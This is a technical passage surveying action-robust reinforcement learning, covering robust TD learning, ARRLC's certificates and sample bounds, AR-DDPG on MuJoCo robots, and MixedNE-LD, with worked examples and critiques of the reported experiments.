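Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · [ r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a) ],

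where β is a learning rate and

V(s′) = (1 − α) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + α · min over b of Q(s′, b).

The second line is the PR-MDP's optimality equation with estimates in place of true values. At α = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning.

The adversary exists only in this formula, so the agent can prepare for attacks without experiencing any in training. It must know or estimate the probability of attack α, and it must also know what the worst action does. Suppose the walker from the earlier example has learned that stepping forward earns a reward of 10 on the ledge and 8 on the flat ground, and all its other estimates are still 0. At α = 0.1, it estimates the ledge's value at 9 and the flat ground's at 7.2, so it heads for the ledge. With β = 0.1, one fall lowers the estimate for stepping off to −10 and the ledge's value to 8. A second fall lowers them to −19 and 7.1, and the walker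 then prefers the flat ground. Klima and colleagues' agents discover such outcomes by taking a random action one time in ten.

A second version of the method builds on Expected SARSA, a TD algorithm that replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the exploring agent would take. Its value estimates therefore account for the agent's own random actions as well as the adversary's.

For any fixed α, both versions converge with probability 1, and the Q-learning version converges to the optimal Q-function of the PR-MDP. The proof reuses the argument that the optimality equation has exactly one solution. It assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, γ below 1, and learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. If α shrinks to zero, the Q-learning version converges to the ordinary optimal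 Q-function. The experiments used γ = 1 and constant learning rates, so they don't meet these conditions.

One experiment used cliff walking, a standard test on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start and the goal are the two bottom corners, and a cliff fills the ten squares between them. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge. At α = 0.1, an adversary has a 65% chance of taking control at least once on the ten squares beside the cliff. One row further up, it would have to take control twice in a row to cause a fall.

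Klima and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 episodes without attacks, then tested it for 50,000 episodes with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2. The robust methods were given the true probability. In the cliff test, they were sometimes no better than SARSA or Expected SARSA. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safe routes. Those two baselines also account for their own random moves, which probably keeps them away from the edge anyway. The second test was a grid with puddles, where one learner moves a robot vertically and another moves it horizontally. This grid has more routes, and robust Q-learning did best on it at every attack probability. Even at 0.001, its route was as short as ordinary Q-learning's but further from the puddles.

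The methods trained with α = 0.1 still beat the baselines in most cases when the attack probability in the test was different. A rough estimate of α may therefore be enough in problems like these.

### ARRLC: two estimates of every action

The convergence theorem does not bound how long learning takes. Liu and colleagues designed an algorithm with such a bound, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC). It learns over K episodes of H steps each, in a problem with S states and A actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted, and the transition probabilities may differ from one step to the next.

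For every step, state and action, ARRLC keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the Q-value. At first the optimistic one equals the number of steps left, which is the most the agent could still earn, and the pessimistic one is 0. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. In the current state, the agent proposes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, and the adversary proposes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate.
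2. A simulated coin toss picks the adversary's action with probability α and the agent's otherwise. The environment executes it.
3. The algorithm records the reward and the next state under the executed action.
4. After the episode, it recomputes the estimates backwards from the last step. For each action it has tried, it adds the average reward to the average value of the next states. It then adds a margin of error to get the optimistic estimate and subtracts the margin to get the pessimistic one.
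5. Each state gets an optimistic value, (1 − α) times the optimistic estimate for the agent's action plus α times that for the adversary's. Its pessimistic value uses the same two actions with the pessimistic estimates.

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries. An untried action keeps a pessimistic estimate of 0, so the adversary tends to choose it and soon finds out whether it is really that bad. This replaces the accidental falls that robust TD learning depends on. However, training executes the harmful actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive robot.

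With high probability, the estimates satisfy

optimistic value ≥ optimal value ≥ value of the agent's policy ≥ pessimistic value.

The first inequality follows from two facts. The agent's action has the highest optimistic estimate, so that estimate is at least the true value of the best action. The adversary's action has an optimistic estimate at least as high as its true value, which is at least the true value of the worst action. The last inequality follows similarly from the pessimistic estimates. The gap between the two outer values is therefore a certificate, a proven limit on how far the policy can be from optimal.

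For example, suppose a problem has a single step, α = 0.1, and the reward is known to lie between 0.7 and 0.9 for "left" and between 0.1 and 0.5 for "right". The agent chooses left and the adversary chooses right. The optimistic value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 and the pessimistic value is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. The policy therefore earns at least 0.64 against the worst adversary and is within 0.22 of optimal. A certificate can overstate the shortfall, as it does here, where the policy is optimal because the two reward ranges do not overlap. ARRLC returns the policy with the smallest certificate it has computed.

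### How many episodes ARRLC needs

An episode's regret is the difference between the optimal value and the value of the policy used in that episode, both measured against the worst adversary. Liu and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the total regret over K episodes is at most of order

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³.

The first term comes from adding up the margins of error. After n tries the margin is about √(v/n), where v is the variance of the next state's value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of all margins is at most √(Σv) · √(Σ1/n). The variances in one episode add up to at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most H², so Σv is at most KH² over K episodes. Σ1/n is about SAH, because each combination of state, action and step contributes only a logarithm. The product is about √(KH² · SAH) = √(SAH³K).

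Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode. The average falls below a chosen accuracy ε after a number of episodes of order

SAH³/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

and the policy with the smallest certificate is at least that good. Halving ε takes four times as many episodes once the first term dominates, which requires ε to be at most about 1/S. Liu and colleagues give the limit as H/S, but this does not follow from their bound.

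The bound shows how the number of episodes needed grows with the size of the problem, but it should not be read as a prediction of training time. Cliff walking has 48 states and 4 actions. With H = 100 and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, ε = 1 corresponds to one fall per episode, and the second term alone comes to 9.2 billion episodes. At the 5 seconds per 100 episodes that Liu and colleagues report, training would take about 15 years. The number is so large partly because the transition probabilities are allowed to differ at every step, so ARRLC learns about the cliff separately for each of the 100 steps even though it never moves.

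### Why robustness adds no cost

No algorithm can learn every ordinary MDP of this kind with fewer than about SAH³/ε² episodes. This lower bound also applies to any algorithm that works for every α, because a PR-MDP with α = 0 is an ordinary MDP. The leading term in ARRLC's bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In the version published in 2024, Liu and colleagues conclude that action robustness requires no additional samples.

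The argument concerns the whole range of α and does not prove that every α is as hard as α = 0. At α = 1 the agent's policy has no effect, so every policy is optimal and no learning is needed.

A PR-MDP is also a zero-sum Markov game, so a general game solver could learn it, but the known solvers need more episodes than ARRLC. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu et al., 2020) introduced Nash-VI, which needs about SABH³/ε² episodes when the players have A and B actions. In a general game the outcome depends on both actions together, so Nash-VI estimates a value for each of the AB pairs. In a PR-MDP both players choose from the same A actions and only one choice takes effect, so A estimates per state and step are enough. Nash-VI therefore needs A times as many episodes as ARRLC, or 4 times as many in cliff walking.

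Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid the pairs by having each player learn independently and estimate only the values of states. The number of samples needed grows with the larger of the two action counts instead of their product, but *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as H⁵SA/ε². This is H² times ARRLC's leading term, or 10,000 times at H = 100. V-learning also needs a complicated procedure to construct its final policy, while ARRLC returns one deterministic policy.

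These factors may come from the algorithms rather than the games. Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a lower bound of H³S(A + B)/ε² for games, which has the same order as ARRLC's sample complexity when A = B.

ARRLC is harder to compare with methods for robust MDPs, where nature changes the transition probabilities. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning with a total-variation set takes as many samples as learning an ordinary MDP if the radius is below about 1 − γ. Other sets can require more samples, and the exact rates are mostly unknown. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) reaches the ordinary rate for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. That result requires a radius below (1 − γ)², which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, whereas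 ARRLC's bound holds for every α.

Robust MDPs also make exploration harder, because nature's changes may lead to states that the agent rarely visits in training. He, Liu and colleagues point out in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* that most earlier work avoided this problem by assuming either a simulator that can start from any state and action or a data set that already covers the important states. An action adversary, unlike nature, can only use actions that the learner can try for itself.

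### Learning without a transition model

ARRLC stores an estimate of every transition probability, which for cliff walking with H = 100 means about 920,000 numbers. Liu and colleagues also give a model-free algorithm, Action Robust Q-learning with UCB-Hoeffding (AR-UCBH), that stores only Q-values, state values and counts, with 19,200 entries in each table of Q-values. The two players choose their actions as in ARRLC, but after each step the algorithm updates only the estimates for the state and action that just occurred. Estimates based on single steps are less stable, so AR-UCBH changes its output policy in a state only if the pessimistic value there does not fall.

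It needs about SAH⁵/ε² episodes, which is H² times ARRLC's leading term. On the t-th try of an action, the new observation gets a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t), so only about the latest 1/H of the observations matter. The margin is also based on the full range of possible values, up to H, rather than their variance. Together these make the squared margin about H³/t, while ARRLC's, averaged over the steps of an episode, is only about H/t.

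Model-free learning does not always need this many samples. For ordinary MDPs, Liu, Yu and colleagues cite a model-free algorithm that reaches the optimal sample complexity of H³SA/ε². AR-UCBH leaves open whether that algorithm's technique carries over to PR-MDPs.

### Tests on a cliff and a pendulum

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on cliff walking and on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a cart that the agent pushes left or right to keep the pole upright. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays within a certain angle. In both tasks, H was 100 and the training strength was α = 0.2. The training environment had no disturbances of its own.

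In the tests, a disturbance sometimes replaced the agent's action, with a probability that varied between runs. The replacement was either a uniformly random action or a fixed one, which was a step down on the grid and a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart. Each result was an average over 100 trajectories. Overall, ARRLC earned much more reward than ORLC, a similar algorithm with certificates but no adversary. It also converged faster than robust TD learning.

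The fixed replacement actions are not the worst possible. In the last column of the grid, a step down leads towards the goal, and a push to the left can help if the pole is leaning left. The tests therefore show robustness to two plausible disturbances, but only the theorem supports the claim about the worst case. The comparison with robust TD learning is about speed, since both methods are designed to find the optimal policy of the same PR-MDP.

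Both methods need a value for α in advance, and their guarantee fails if the adversary's true strength is higher than that value. ARRLC also needs a record of which action the environment executed, because it assigns each observation to that action. This record is automatically available in a simulator that ARRLC controls, but on a machine whose motors sometimes fail unnoticed, ARRLC would mix up the effects of different actions.

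### Beyond tables

A table can store the pendulum's angle and speed only if they are rounded. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) had already used a similar pair of estimates without a table. Its algorithm, RH-UCRL, fits a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent picks the policy with the best worst-case reward under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. The adversary then picks the policy that lowers the agent's reward most under the least favourable dynamics that fit the data. The two sets of dynamics become more similar as data accumulate.

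The average regret of RH-UCRL goes to zero for some common classes of smooth dynamics, but the regret bound grows extremely fast with the episode length H. For one standard class (Gaussian processes with a squared-exponential kernel), the bound contains a logarithm raised to the power (p + q + q̄)(H + 1)/2, where p, q and q̄ are the dimensions of the state, the agent's action and the adversary's action. For a pendulum on a cart, where p = 4 and each player applies one force, the power is 303 at H = 100. The theorem also compares the agent only with the best deterministic policy, which in an NR-MDP may be worse than the best stochastic one.

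The experiments are more encouraging. Curi and colleagues tested noisy actions on six simulated robots, with α known. They measured worst-case reward by fixing the agent's policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes, which is a harder test than a fixed push. RH-UCRL mostly had higher worst-case reward than the other methods, including the deep learning algorithm of Tessler and colleagues. The same method trained without an adversary did well on average but very badly in the worst case. Versions with less deliberate exploration did better with noisy actions than in tests where the adversary had its own set of forces. Curi and colleagues suggest that the agent's own exploration may be enough when both players share the same actions.

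Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, also require a second total, such as a safety score, to stay above a threshold whatever the adversary does. The adversary that most harms the reward may not be the one that most harms safety. The usual method, which adds the two totals with an adjustable weight, can fail because it assumes a single adversary for both. Ganguly et al. instead subtract a large fixed penalty for any shortfall in safety, and prove that the average regret and the average shortfall both go to zero. Their adversary has its own actions, so the result covers more than disturbed actions, but it gives no sharper bound for PR-MDPs.

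Learning from recorded data removes the need for risky exploration, but a log of a competent operator contains few disastrous actions. It therefore provides little information for estimating the minimum of Q(s, b), which a PR-MDP requires. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) and *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) study this problem for robots. The 2025 paper follows training on recorded data with adversarial training online.

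## Action-robust DDPG and its tests on simulated robots

RH-UCRL learns a model of a robot's dynamics. Tessler and colleagues had earlier trained neural networks for both players without such a model. They adapted DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015), and called the result Action-Robust DDPG (AR-DDPG).

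### DDPG

Q-learning has to find the action with the highest Q-value at every step. With continuous actions, this means solving an optimisation problem each time, which is too slow. Rounding each motor's force to a few levels does not help much, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of motors. DDPG instead trains an actor μ, which outputs one action for each state, alongside a critic Q.

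The critic learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an executed action a, a reward r and a next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · Q⁻(s′, μ⁻(s′)).

The minus signs mark target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the two trained networks. In Lillicrap and colleagues' settings, each update moves the copies' weights 0.1% of the way toward the trained networks' weights. Without target networks, each update to the critic also shifts the critic's own target, and DDPG learned very poorly in many tasks.

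The actor's parameters θ move in the direction

∇μ(s) · ∇Q(s, a), evaluated at a = μ(s).

The first factor is how the action changes with θ, and the second is how the critic's estimate changes with the action. If the estimate rises with more torque, the update makes the actor output more torque in that state.

Consecutive steps are too similar to learn from in order, so DDPG stores the latest million steps in a buffer and trains on random batches of 64. It explores by adding Ornstein–Uhlenbeck (OU) noise to the actions. Each noise value is close to the previous one, so the robot pushes in the same direction for several steps and builds up speed.

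DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks using the same settings for all of them. The critic's estimates were accurate in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole, and less accurate in harder ones.

### Two policies and one critic

AR-DDPG adds a third network, the adversary μ̄, which also outputs one action for each state. The critic estimates the Q-function of the two policies combined. It takes the executed action as input, so both players can share it.

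| | PR-MDP | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action, before exploration noise | μ(s) with probability 1 − α, otherwise μ̄(s) | x = (1 − α)μ(s) + αμ̄(s) |
| Critic's target | r + γ[(1 − α)Q⁻(s′, μ⁻(s′)) + αQ⁻(s′, μ̄⁻(s′))] | r + γQ⁻(s′, (1 − α)μ⁻(s′) + αμ̄⁻(s′)) |
| Actor's gradient (moves up) | (1 − α) · ∇μ(s) · ∇Q at μ(s) | (1 − α) · ∇μ(s) · ∇Q at x |
| Adversary's gradient (moves down) | α · ∇μ̄(s) · ∇Q at μ̄(s) | α · ∇μ̄(s) · ∇Q at x |

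The PR target resembles the value formula in Klima and colleagues' robust Q-learning, but uses the outputs of two networks instead of the exact maximum and minimum. It averages over both outcomes of the coin toss, so the toss adds no noise to the target.

The PR gradients follow from the value of a state under the two policies,

V(s) = (1 − α) · Q(s, μ(s)) + α · Q(s, μ̄(s)).

A small change in θ changes the actor's current action, which affects V(s) at the rate (1 − α) · ∇μ(s) · ∇Q. It also changes the actor's actions in later states, where the same calculation applies. Adding up these effects gives the gradient in the table, averaged over the states that the two policies visit together. The adversary's current action adds no term because it does not depend on θ.

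The result is the ordinary DDPG gradient multiplied by 1 − α for the actor and by α for the adversary. Tessler and colleagues compare this factor to a change in the learning rate. Adam, the optimiser that Lillicrap and colleagues used, nearly removes this effect because it divides each gradient by a running average of its size.

The players therefore affect each other's updates only through the critic, whose target includes both players' future actions, and through the states that enter the buffer. This matches the earlier result that an agent in a PR-MDP picks its current action as if nothing could disturb that action.

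### Opposite directions on the same slope

In the NR version, the two players follow the slope of Q at the blended action x in opposite directions. Two earlier examples at α = 0.1 show what can happen when both use exact gradients and the same learning rate.

With the reward x², suppose both players start at 0.5. The slope is positive, so the actor moves to 1 and the adversary moves to −1. The executed action is then 0.8 and the reward is 0.64, the most that any fixed action can guarantee. The agent would earn 1 by jumping to −1, but gradient steps never take it there because the reward falls to 0 on the way. Small steps avoid the endless switching seen in policy iteration, but the agent still gets less than the 0.81 that a random choice guarantees. Whether it ends at 1 or −1 depends on where it starts.

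With the reward −x², the executed action moves to 0. The slope there is zero, so the adversary stops moving, although a push in either direction would lower the reward. The critic then values the agent's policy at 0, even though no policy can guarantee more than −0.01. The error is small here but grows with the steepness of the peak. A gradient-trained NR adversary may therefore do little damage near steep peaks, where the agent most needs protection.

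The PR adversary follows the gradient of the Q-value at its own action, so it does not get stuck at the action that maximizes the agent's Q-value. It can still settle at a local minimum that is not the global one. For example, suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the Q-value is −(a − 0.3)², and the adversary starts at 0.5. It moves to 1, where the value is −0.49, and does not reach −1, where the value is −1.69.

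### One training step

In Tessler and colleagues' pseudocode, each step of the simulated robot involves the following operations:

1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action. The algorithm tosses the coin or blends the proposals, adds any exploration noise and executes the result.
2. The buffer stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state.
3. The algorithm draws N batches from the buffer. After each one, it updates the actor and the critic.
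4. It draws another batch and updates the adversary once.
5. The target networks move slightly towards the trained ones.

As an example of the critic's target, take a robot with one motor, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A recorded step earned a reward of 2. In the next state, the actor's target network proposes 0.5 and the adversary's proposes −0.8, and the target critic values these actions at 100 and 60. The PR target is

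2 + 0.99 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60) = 97.04.

Ordinary DDPG would ignore the adversary, giving a target of 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. In the NR version, the blended action is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.37. If the critic's value for that action is 98, the target is 2 + 0.99 × 98 = 99.02.

The PR target is lower here because it includes the full effect of the adversary's action one time in ten. The actor then learns to avoid states where the two values differ greatly.

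### Where practice departs from theory

AR-DDPG follows the outline of Soft PR-PI, but it differs from the algorithm in the convergence theorem in several ways:

- **Best response.** Soft PR-PI computes the agent's best response before each change to the adversary. AR-DDPG takes N gradient steps instead, because it is hard to tell when a network has converged.
- **Mixing.** In Soft PR-PI, the adversary moves some probability to a new action and keeps the rest on its old ones. The adversary in AR-DDPG always has a single action per state, and each update shifts that action slightly.
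- **Visited states.** The gradient formulas average over states that the current policies visit, while the buffer also holds states from older policies.
- **Approximation.** The theorem assumes exact values for finitely many states. The critic only estimates them, and both players exploit its errors.
- **Noisy actions.** A deterministic actor cannot represent the stochastic policy that an NR-MDP may require.

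### Tuning on Hopper

The experiments used robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Tessler and colleagues tuned both versions on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and then applied the chosen settings to other tasks. They varied three things:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Adversary's strength α | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 |
| Actor updates per adversary update | 2, 5, 10, 20 |
| Exploration | none, OU noise, parameter-space noise |

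The baseline was DDPG with parameter-space noise, which perturbs the networks' weights instead of their outputs. This setup had performed best among the DDPG runs. Each configuration was trained with five random seeds, and the final policies ran for 100 episodes. These tests had no adversary but used robot masses that had not occurred in training.

Tessler and colleagues published the scores as charts without a table of numbers, so it is easier to see which method scored higher than by how much. The PR version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse at lower or higher values. It also beat the baseline when trained without exploration noise, which suggests that the adversary's interference provided enough exploration by itself.

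The NR version often did about as well, but its scores showed no clear pattern, and a slight change in one setting could change the result greatly. The examples above suggest that this may happen because a deterministic actor can settle on different actions depending on where it starts.

For the PR version, Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1, ten actor updates per adversary update and parameter-space noise. OU noise scored higher in some configurations, but parameter-space noise was more stable, so they expected it to work better on new tasks. They preferred 0.1 to 0.15 because a larger α gives the adversary more control. For the NR version, they chose α = 0.1, OU noise and one actor update per adversary update, although that ratio is not in their list of candidates.

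Hopper is a weak test of these choices because Tessler and colleagues used Hopper scores to make them. Even if every configuration were equally good, some would score higher by luck, and the best of 20 would score on average about one standard deviation more than the best of three. The results on other tasks do not have this problem.

Five seeds also leave considerable uncertainty, because DDPG's results can vary a lot between runs. When Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on a two-legged walker, it averaged 0.71 over five runs, and its best score was 1.57. On this scale, a random agent scores 0 and a planning algorithm with full access to the simulator scores 1.

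### Results on other robots

On the other MuJoCo tasks, Tessler and colleagues tested the policies in two ways. In one test, they replaced the agent's action with a random one, with varying probability. In the other, they changed the robot's mass.

In most tasks, both versions earned more reward than DDPG when disturbed. They also earned more without disturbances, which Tessler and colleagues had not expected. The PR version did better than the NR version on Hopper but not on every task. Most of the gains came without further tuning, so the settings from Hopper carried over reasonably well.

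Neither test measures the reward against the worst adversary of a given strength, the quantity that defines a PR-MDP or an NR-MDP. The PR guarantee also does not cover a lasting change of mass in a deterministic simulator, so when the PR version does well on a heavier robot, it is generalising beyond that guarantee.

The scores date from 2019 and are hard to compare with later ones, because robust reinforcement learning had no standard benchmark until *RRLS* (2024) introduced six MuJoCo tasks with fixed uncertainty sets. Other researchers also ran AR-DDPG under different conditions. Curi and colleagues, for example, used it as a baseline for noisy actions at α = 0.3, which is outside the range tuned on Hopper.

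### The inverted pendulum

The PR version did worse than ordinary DDPG on the inverted pendulum, where the task is to keep a pole balanced. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings, which came from Hopper, may not suit a pendulum, or that an adversary with α = 0.1 may be too strong for the agent to solve the task.

This adversary's strength depends on how many harmful actions in a row it needs to topple the pole. If the agent fully recovers whenever it regains control in time, the pole stays up for an average of 10 steps when one harmful action is enough, 110 when it takes two in a row, and 1,110 when it takes three.

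In the case where one action is enough, training against the adversary also has no benefit. Every state is equally exposed, so the agent cannot protect itself by avoiding some of them. If an upright pole earns 1 per step and a fall earns nothing, then

V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.99 · V).

This is the value of an undisturbed task with rewards of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.891 instead of 0.99. The adversary therefore makes the agent give little weight to rewards more than about 9 steps ahead, instead of about 100, but doesn't make it more careful.

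ARRLC learned to balance a pendulum at α = 0.2, so a strong adversary does not make every pendulum unsolvable, although that version of the task may have left more time to recover. Another possible reason for the failure is that DDPG already learned the task well, so any help from the adversary mattered less. In Lillicrap and colleagues' experiments, DDPG averaged 0.95 at balancing a pole on a cart, close to the planner's score of 1, compared with 0.68 on their version of Hopper.

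### Collecting data without the adversary

To find out why the scores improved, Tessler and colleagues repeated the training with only the actor controlling the robot. The adversary still appeared in the critic's target and in the gradients, but none of its actions reached the environment. If this worked, a robot could learn a robust policy while taking fewer harmful actions in training.

The NR version's scores improved with the changed updates alone, and the adversary's interference added only a little stability. The PR version improved only with both. Tessler and colleagues found this difference surprising.

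One likely reason is that the two versions need different data. When α = 0.1 and actions lie between −1 and 1, the blended action in an NR-MDP differs from the actor's by at most 0.2. OU noise with Lillicrap and colleagues' settings has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so ordinary exploration already covers this range.

In a PR-MDP, the adversary's action can differ from the robot's by as much as 2. If the robot never executes such actions, the critic has to extrapolate their values. The adversary then moves towards actions to which the critic wrongly assigns very low values, and the robot collects no data that would correct the error. The tabular algorithms avoid this problem by trying harmful actions, either by chance or on purpose.

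### Giving the adversary more updates

In the second follow-up test, the adversary made more updates than the actor. In the main experiments, the actor made at least as many updates as the adversary, so it had time to respond to each change in the adversary. Tessler and colleagues regard that arrangement as an approximation of the min-max problem, in which the adversary commits first. The second test instead approximates the max-min problem.

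In theory, the order in which the agent and adversary commit should not matter for the PR-MDP, but a deterministic agent in an NR-MDP may earn less when it commits first. In the experiment, giving the adversary more updates lowered performance, contrary to the result for the PR-MDP.

This does not contradict the theorem, which compares exact solutions. Tessler and colleagues kept the total number of training steps the same, so the actor had fewer updates. Reversing a 10:1 ratio, for instance, reduces the actor's share of updates from 91% to 9%. They also suggest that an adversary that converges faster may drive the actor to a poor solution sooner.

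The theorem also concerns only the reward against the worst adversary. Two policies with the same worst-case reward can get different rewards under random replacement, on a heavier robot, or with no disturbance. A fairer test would give the actor the same number of updates in both cases, then train a new adversary against each finished policy.

### Regularisation and other explanations

Tessler and colleagues conclude from the undisturbed scores that action robustness can act as implicit regularisation. Regularisation means restricting a model during training so that it fits the training data less closely and does better on new cases. Regularisation is a natural explanation for better scores on robots with unfamiliar masses.

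It is less obvious why training with an adversary should help when nothing disturbs the robot in the test. Without disturbances, no robust policy can get more reward on average than the ordinary optimal policy. So if AR-DDPG beats DDPG in such a test, DDPG must have failed to find the optimal policy, and the adversary must somehow have helped learning.

Better exploration is one explanation for the improvement. The evidence for it is strongest in the PR version, which beat the baseline without exploration noise and whose advantage depended on the adversary's interference. But exploration cannot be the whole explanation, because the changed updates were also necessary. In the NR version, most of the improvement remained when the adversary did not affect the data, so the updates are probably the cause.

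The updates may help by reducing errors in the critic. Lillicrap and colleagues note that Q-learning tends to overestimate values. An actor makes this worse by favouring actions that the critic overrates, whereas the PR adversary favours actions that the critic underrates. If both errors have size e, the error in the PR critic's estimate of the next state's value is 0.9e − 0.1e = 0.8e at α = 0.1, instead of e. This would be a kind of regularisation and would fit the failure on the pendulum, a type of task where DDPG's critic was already accurate. Tessler and colleagues did not measure the critic's errors, so this explanation is untested.

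Some of the benefit may also come from preparing for random actions rather than harmful ones. Shani and colleagues' exploration-conscious version of DDPG, which has no adversary, greatly improved scores without disturbances on HalfCheetah but did not improve them on Hopper.

Eysenbach and Levine's comparison points to the same conclusion for changed masses, since maximum-entropy learning with a large entropy coefficient used no adversary but kept up with AR-DDPG. The underlying learning algorithm may explain part of this result, but the contrast between large and small entropy coefficients suggests that randomness also contributed.

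Some of the improvement could also come from extra training, unless the baseline had equally many updates. In the pseudocode, the PR version updates the actor and critic ten times for every step the robot takes, while DDPG as originally published updates them once.

A direct test would replace the adversary with random actions at the same rate, include those actions in the critic's target and keep the number of updates the same. If scores without disturbances improved as much as with AR-DDPG, the adversary would be unnecessary for that improvement. Tessler and colleagues did not run this comparison.

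## Later deep algorithms: sampled policies, worst-case critics and adaptive noise

AR-DDPG trains an adversary network with plain gradient steps, and the designer fixes the adversary's strength in advance. Later algorithms changed each of these choices. MixedNE-LD adds noise to both players' updates so that the players are less likely to settle on a poor pair of policies. A2P adjusts the adversary's strength during training. OA-TD3 drops the adversary network and uses a second critic to find the worst perturbation.

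### Gradient steps that stop in the wrong place

Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that both players' gradients can vanish at points that are not equilibria. In their example, the agent picks a number θ to maximise, and the adversary a number ω to minimise,

f = θ²ω² − θω,

with both numbers between −2 and 2. If neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is θ = ω = 0, where f = 0. An agent that plays θ = 0 gets 0 whatever the adversary does.

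The slope of f is ω(2θω − 1) with respect to the agent's parameter θ and θ(2θω − 1) with respect to the adversary's parameter ω. Both slopes are zero wherever θω = 0.5. At those points f is at its minimum of −0.25, which is the worst possible outcome for the agent and the best for the adversary, but the agent cannot use its gradient to move away because the gradient is zero.

If both players follow their gradients in very small steps, the agent's changes to θ² and the adversary's changes to ω² are equal and opposite, so θ² + ω² stays constant. The pair (θ, ω) therefore moves along a circle around the equilibrium. Starting from θ = 1 and ω = 1.5, where f = 0.75, both players stop at θ ≈ 1.78 and ω ≈ 0.28, where θω = 0.5 and f = −0.25.

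Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this happens from every start with θω above 0.5, but other starts fail too. Any circle of radius greater than 1 crosses the curve θω = 0.5, so every start at a distance between 1 and 2 from the equilibrium ends on that curve. On a smaller circle, the players go round forever without reaching the equilibrium.

The extra-gradient method, which takes a trial step before each real one, did better than plain gradient steps when it started near the equilibrium, but got stuck in the same way when it started further away. Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, keeps θω constant, so it cannot reach the equilibrium unless θω starts at zero.

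### MixedNE-LD: noise in the weights

MixedNE-LD (mixed Nash equilibrium via Langevin dynamics) looks for a probability distribution over networks for each player. It samples from these distributions by adding noise to every gradient step. The agent's update is

θ ← θ + η · gradient + √(2η) · σ · ξ,

where θ now stands for the network's weights, η is the step size, σ sets the amount of noise and ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The adversary's update has a minus sign before the gradient. If the opponent never changed, a long run of small updates like this would visit good weights more often than bad ones without stopping at any of them.

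Storing a distribution over networks is impractical, so the algorithm uses averages of their weights. In each round, a player takes K noisy steps against the weights its opponent had at the start of the round. It keeps a running average of its own weights during these steps, then moves most of the way from its old weights to that average.

In the example, noise helps because the agent is at the bottom of a valley, where a push either way gives it a slope to climb. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that from any point with θω = 0.5, two noisy steps with σ = 1 reduce the expected product to

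0.5 − 4η² · [ η(θ² + ω²) + 14η² ].

The expected product at the stopping point above falls to about 0.481 with η = 0.1, but it falls by only about 0.00001 with η = 0.01. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the drift but does not show that the players reach the equilibrium. In a demonstration with σ = 0.01 and 50 inner steps per round, the players stayed near the curve for a few rounds and then left it.

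The example is also not an NR-MDP, because f depends on the product of the two numbers rather than on a blend of them. In a one-step NR-MDP with equal learning rates, the executed action moves at (1 − 2α) times the slope of the reward, as long as neither player is at a limit. When α is below 0.5, the agent's push is stronger than the adversary's, so the executed action climbs out of valleys. The agent can still get stuck on a low peak when a higher one exists elsewhere. Noise may help with that too, but this has to be tested experimentally.

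MixedNE-LD also ends with a single network per player, which fixes one action per state, so it cannot randomize with the coin toss that guarantees 0.81 instead of 0.64 in the squared-reward example. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe their aim as more stable training rather than a better kind of solution.

### Tests with and without an adversary

Kamalaruban and colleagues built MixedNE-LD into DDPG and trained it on NR-MDPs with α = 0.1. They used eight MuJoCo tasks, five random seeds and half a million steps per run. For comparison, they trained the same two players with plain gradient steps, as in AR-DDPG, and with an extra-gradient method. The main tests varied the robot's mass or the friction, without an adversary.

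According to their charts, MixedNE-LD was more robust than both alternatives. It also did better on the inverted pendulum, which they describe as a failure case for the earlier work. However, Tessler and colleagues reported that failure in the PR version, where the adversary can replace a whole action. MixedNE-LD succeeded in the NR version, where the adversary can shift an action by at most 0.2, so this does not show that noisy updates would have solved the harder PR version.

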